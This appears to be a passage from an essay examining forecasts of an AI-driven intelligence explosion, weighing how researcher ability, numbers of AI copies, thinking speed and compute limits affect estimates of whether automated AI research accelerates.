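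Forethought uses a λ of 0.3, with a range from 0.15 to 0.6. It starts with an exponent of 0.6 to account for the usual losses when people work in parallel, then halves it because it attributes only half of software progress to researchers' labour and the rest to computing power for experiments. In the table, the genius is equivalent to having 46 times as many researchers if λ is 0.6, and 4.6 million times as many if λ is 0.15.

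Faster thinking speeds up progress more than extra copies do in this model, because one fast researcher doesn't duplicate anyone's work. Suppose a company replaces each of its researchers with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast. The extra copies make progress about 2.8 times as fast ($30^{0.3}$), and the extra speed makes it about 5.5 times as fast ($30^{0.5}$), for a total of about 15. Matching the gain from speed with copies alone would take about 290 times as many copies.

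### Where the conversion decides the forecast

The value of ability also affects whether progress accelerates. In Forethought's model, acceleration depends on $r$, the number of times software doubles when total research effort doubles. Once AI systems do all the research, progress speeds up if $r$ is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

Davidson and his co-author start with an $r$ of about 1.4, from data on how efficiently computer-vision systems learn. But a company can also use a more efficient method to train a more capable model. They therefore estimate how many times the number of copies would have to double to be as useful as the ability gained from one doubling of *effective training compute* (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods). Small machine-learning experiments suggest about 1.7, and studies of human productivity about 2.5. They choose 2, which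 raises $r$ from 1.4 to 2.8. Several other corrections, mostly downward, bring their final median to 1.2.

If the gain in ability had been counted as 1.7 doublings of copies, with the other corrections kept in proportion, $r$ would have been almost exactly 1, meaning steady progress. Counting it as 2.5 doublings would have made $r$ about 1.5, and counting it as only one would have made $r$ about 0.6. Choosing between two rough estimates of what ability is worth can therefore change the forecast from steady progress to acceleration.

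Forethought also estimates $r$ without any gains in ability, and gets between 1 and 2. That estimate leaves out several of the downward corrections in the main one, so it doesn't show that the forecast would hold without the conversion. Forethought gives $r$ a range from 0.4 to 3.6, calls the whole model a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and estimates a roughly 60 percent chance that progress accelerates after the initial boost.

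Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, makes a related criticism of models in which AI systems do research as well as people and become steadily cheaper to run. He says such a model describes an "efficiency explosion", or more exactly an explosion in the amount of labour, and leaves out intelligence itself. He accepts that it may be a useful lower bound, since the systems could also work on becoming more intelligent. Forethought's conversion is an attempt to account for intelligence.

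### A survey of eight friends

One estimate of the value of ability comes from a survey for *AI 2027*, reported in *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025). Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher, rather than its median researcher. Eight people answered, and the median answer was 6.25 times. When the question covered only research taste, the median was 3.25, close to the AI Futures Model's 3.7.

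A 6.25-fold gain is equivalent to having about 450 times as many median researchers if λ is 0.3, but only 39 times as many if λ is 0.5. The survey didn't ask about numbers of researchers, so these multiples depend on the assumed λ as much as on the answers.

Real companies already employ some top people, so making everyone as good as the best would yield a gain of less than 6.25 times. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that a real company is halfway between the two imaginary ones in multiplicative terms, so the gain is $\sqrt{6.25}$, or 2.5 times, with a 90 percent range of 1.25 to 5.

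The forecasters then reduce the total because copies of one system would lack the variety of a human staff and could share the same blind spots. They admit that the size of this reduction is a wild guess, and their estimates range from a 5 percent slowdown to a slowdown of about three-quarters. Near the middle of that range, the pace roughly halves, which cancels most of the 2.5-fold gain. So even in one of the most dramatic forecasts, replacing a company's staff with copies of its best researcher might help only slightly, apart from the benefits of the copies' greater speed and number.

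Davidson also used the eight answers to the AI 2027 survey to check Forethought's conversion. He calculated that his median settings make researchers four times as productive for every tenfold increase in effective training compute. He then combined the survey with another forecaster's estimate of how much computing separates a worse expert from a better one. This gave a gain of only 1.5 times because he had mistakenly used the 2.5 figure, while using 6.25 gave 2.2 times.

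In Forethought's model, a gain of 2.2 would put $r$ at about 0.7, and progress would slow down. The true figure is probably higher, since the other forecaster assumed that some of the computing would go to running more copies and faster thinking. But a forecast of accelerating progress shouldn't depend on the choice between two figures from eight friends.

The question is also hard to answer because nobody has worked at a company where everyone is as good as the best person there. The respondents may have been thinking of people who were productive partly because they had excellent colleagues and large computing budgets, and they might have had different kinds of ability in mind. As friends of Kokotajlo and Lifland, who forecast rapid AI progress, they may not be typical of researchers either, though Kokotajlo and Lifland had expected a lower answer, about 4.

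### What pay can show

Kokotajlo and Lifland also point to the very high and rising pay of top AI researchers as a sign that their ability matters. They add that pay differs much more between the median researcher and the best than between the median and the worst, perhaps because companies don't hire people below a certain level.

The offers became much larger soon afterward. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. That summer the *New York Times* reported that Meta had offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $250 million over four years, perhaps a hundred times what an ordinary engineer at such a company earns over the same period.

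Someone can earn this much without being a hundred times as good as their peers. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on computing power for research, and one person's judgement makes that spending 1 percent more productive. The improvement is worth $100 million a year, although it raises the company's research taste only from 1 to 1.01. Buying more chips can therefore raise pay enormously even if differences in ability stay the same.

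Pay offers also reflect a researcher's value to one company rather than to the world. If a researcher moves from OpenAI to Meta, OpenAI may lose much of what Meta gains, and Meta may be paying partly for knowledge of OpenAI's methods or for a name that attracts other recruits. The net impact of the move is the difference between what the researcher would have done at each company, which could be close to zero. Pay can also understate a researcher's value, since other companies and the public benefit from ideas that spread. High offers are reasonable evidence that companies believe the best people are hard to replace, but they don't give a usable estimate of taste.

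### Whether extra copies help as much as the models assume

Tests that vary the number of agents running the same model show diminishing returns, and Naam argues that returns diminish much faster than the forecasting models assume. He thinks that adding agents mostly makes work faster, and that the ability to solve harder problems grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of agents, or more slowly, and may level off completely. Logarithmic returns are too weak to sustain an accelerating loop if each doubling of software efficiency requires a fixed percentage more research than the last.

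One paper Naam criticises is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose more than 20 co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Davidson and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Naam, the paper assumes that, at a given level of software, doubling effective research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast, which corresponds to a λ of about 1.4. On that assumption, a hundred times as much labour would make progress about 570 times as fast, compared with 4 times as fast at a λ of 0.3. Only about 5.3 times as much labour would match a person who speeds progress tenfold.

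A λ above 1 is hard to defend for identical copies, since it means each additional researcher adds more than the last. Chan and colleagues say that additional researchers may duplicate one another's work. But their "effective" workforce also grows when the systems become smarter and faster, so the 2.6 isn't a direct prediction about copies. Their main evidence comes from historical estimates of $r$ between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. They calculate that if $r$ stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed research, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. They say this finding relies on limited data and simplified assumptions.

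Naam also compares OpenAI researchers' use of AI with how much research they do. They used 124 times as many tokens per person but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. Counting tokens as researchers would put λ at about 0.1, but the two aren't equivalent, and some of the tokens may have gone into designing better experiments or into work other than experiments. The comparison is still a good reason not to assume that a large rise in AI activity means an equally large rise in research.

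Davidson responds to this kind of objection by saying that most of the "copies" in his model stand for greater ability, which he expects to produce a large part of the progress, and probably most of it. His model assumes that each tripling of copies helps as much as the last. He calls this "unrealistic in the extreme" for literal copies, but thinks it reasonable when the numbers mainly stand for ability that keeps improving. He says the model makes two unrealistic assumptions that "(hopefully!) roughly cancel out".

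This answers much of Naam's objection, because an experiment that adds copies of one model can't measure the gain from a better model, which might be large even when extra copies add little. The tests that Naam relies on were also short, and most measured teams' scores rather than their speed.

But the answer makes the forecast depend on an assumption with even less evidence. Experiments can measure the effect of growing a team from 100 agents to 1,000, but nobody can yet measure whether a researcher 12 standard deviations above the median would be 1.5 times as productive as one at 11. The gains might shrink as systems approach a limit on how much anyone can learn from an experiment.

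A reader suggested to Davidson that the most intelligent researcher in the world has a special advantage, because nobody else has already found the ideas that are easy for that researcher and nearly impossible for everyone else. The tenth-best researcher, by contrast, competes with nine better ones who may have found the same ideas first. Davidson thought this could mean that comparing median and top researchers underestimates the value of ability at the very top. The advantage would be smaller if several companies had equally capable AI systems, since each could find what the others missed.

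A better experiment would give the same research problem to teams of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents and repeat this with increasingly capable models, with equal computing power for every team's experiments. If 100 agents running on an older model made progress as fast as 10 running on a newer one, the exchange rate between those two models would be 10. The result would apply only to that kind of problem, but it would be better evidence than the opinions the forecasts now use.

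### Waiting for computers and for results

A shortage of computing power can limit the gains from having either more capable researchers or more of them. Kokotajlo and Lifland used an informal poll in which six AI safety researchers estimated how fast they would work with a tenth of their computing power. The median answer was 60 percent of their current speed. The two forecasters lowered this to 40 percent for researchers at leading companies, whose experiments are larger, and to about 22 percent for a thirtieth of the computing power. Researchers who think 30 times as fast have a thirtieth as much computing power for each hour of thought, so by this estimate they would make progress about 7 times as fast instead of 30.

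Forethought cites another small survey, in which five researchers considered the effect of having 30 AI copies of every employee, each working 30 times as fast, while computing power kept growing at its recent rate. They estimated that overall AI progress would be between about 2 and 20 times as fast, with a geometric mean of 5. Forethought assumes that only half of recent progress came from software, so it converts this to a gain of about tenfold in the pace of software progress, far less than the 900-fold increase in labour.

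When computing power is limited, a researcher with good taste makes more progress with it. If they choose experiments that are three times as informative, the same chips produce three times as much progress. This is why the AI Futures Model gives taste so much weight once coding takes little effort. *TasteVal* (2026) measures taste this way. If a human expert needs 20 hours on a graphics chip to reach some score and an AI system's choice of experiments reaches it in 10, the system has a compute multiplier of 2.

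But taste can't always replace a large experiment. A method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and a researcher may have to train the large one to find out. Chan and colleagues say that if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest software progress alone couldn't cause an intelligence explosion. Researchers can already predict some results from very small experiments, so nobody knows whether experiments have to grow that way.

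Some work also has to happen in order. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No matter how many engineers join the team, they can't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find an improvement, install it, test it and then build on the result. Standard growth models include diminishing returns, but they still allow arbitrarily fast progress with enough researchers.

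Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on how many researchers can usefully work at once. In simplified form, if $N$ is the number of researchers and $P$ is the ceiling,

$$\text{pace of progress} \propto \min(N, P)^{\lambda}.$$

If the ceiling is 1,000 times the present number and λ is 0.37, extra researchers can make progress at most about 13 times as fast, so no number of them could match someone who makes it 20 times as fast. Better tools for dividing and combining work can raise the ceiling. The usual forecasts still hold if these tools improve at least as quickly as the research workforce grows. Otherwise, an explosion might come later or not at all.

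Copies of an AI system have an advantage because they can share code and experiment logs without years of training, but they also share biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, who disagreed with Einstein about what the theory meant. He expects developers to eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, though he says they are much less varied today.

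More able researchers can wait less by needing fewer steps, but they still have to wait for each one. Ord calls the time for one trip round the feedback loop the *generation time*. If each new model takes three months to train, a company can go round the loop only four times a year. If each generation were twice as capable as the last, capability would grow 16-fold in a year. That is extremely fast, but Ord shows that growth towards infinity at a definite date, which some of the forecasting models predict on paper, would also require the generation time to shrink rapidly towards zero. Companies could shorten the loop by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, or by training more efficiently, but Chan and colleagues note that nobody knows how far either method can go.

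### Where human experts would still be useful

Scarce human experts may be better than even very capable AI systems at some questions. In "Genius on Demand" (2025), the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb model a world with two kinds of knowledge worker. Routine workers apply existing knowledge and become less reliable as a question gets further from a known answer. Geniuses can create new knowledge, but this gets harder the further a question is from what is known. When geniuses are scarce, they should mostly work at the edges of a field and leave the gaps between known answers to routine workers. If AI systems supply cheap but less efficient genius, human geniuses should move to the questions furthest from existing knowledge, where their advantage is greatest. Routine workers fare worse, and may have nothing left to do if AI systems become almost as efficient as human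 geniuses. The model assumes that AI's disadvantage grows with distance from existing knowledge. The alphaXiv agents introduced new concepts much less often than people did, which gives this assumption some support. If AI systems became equally good at distant questions, human experts would lose their advantage there too.
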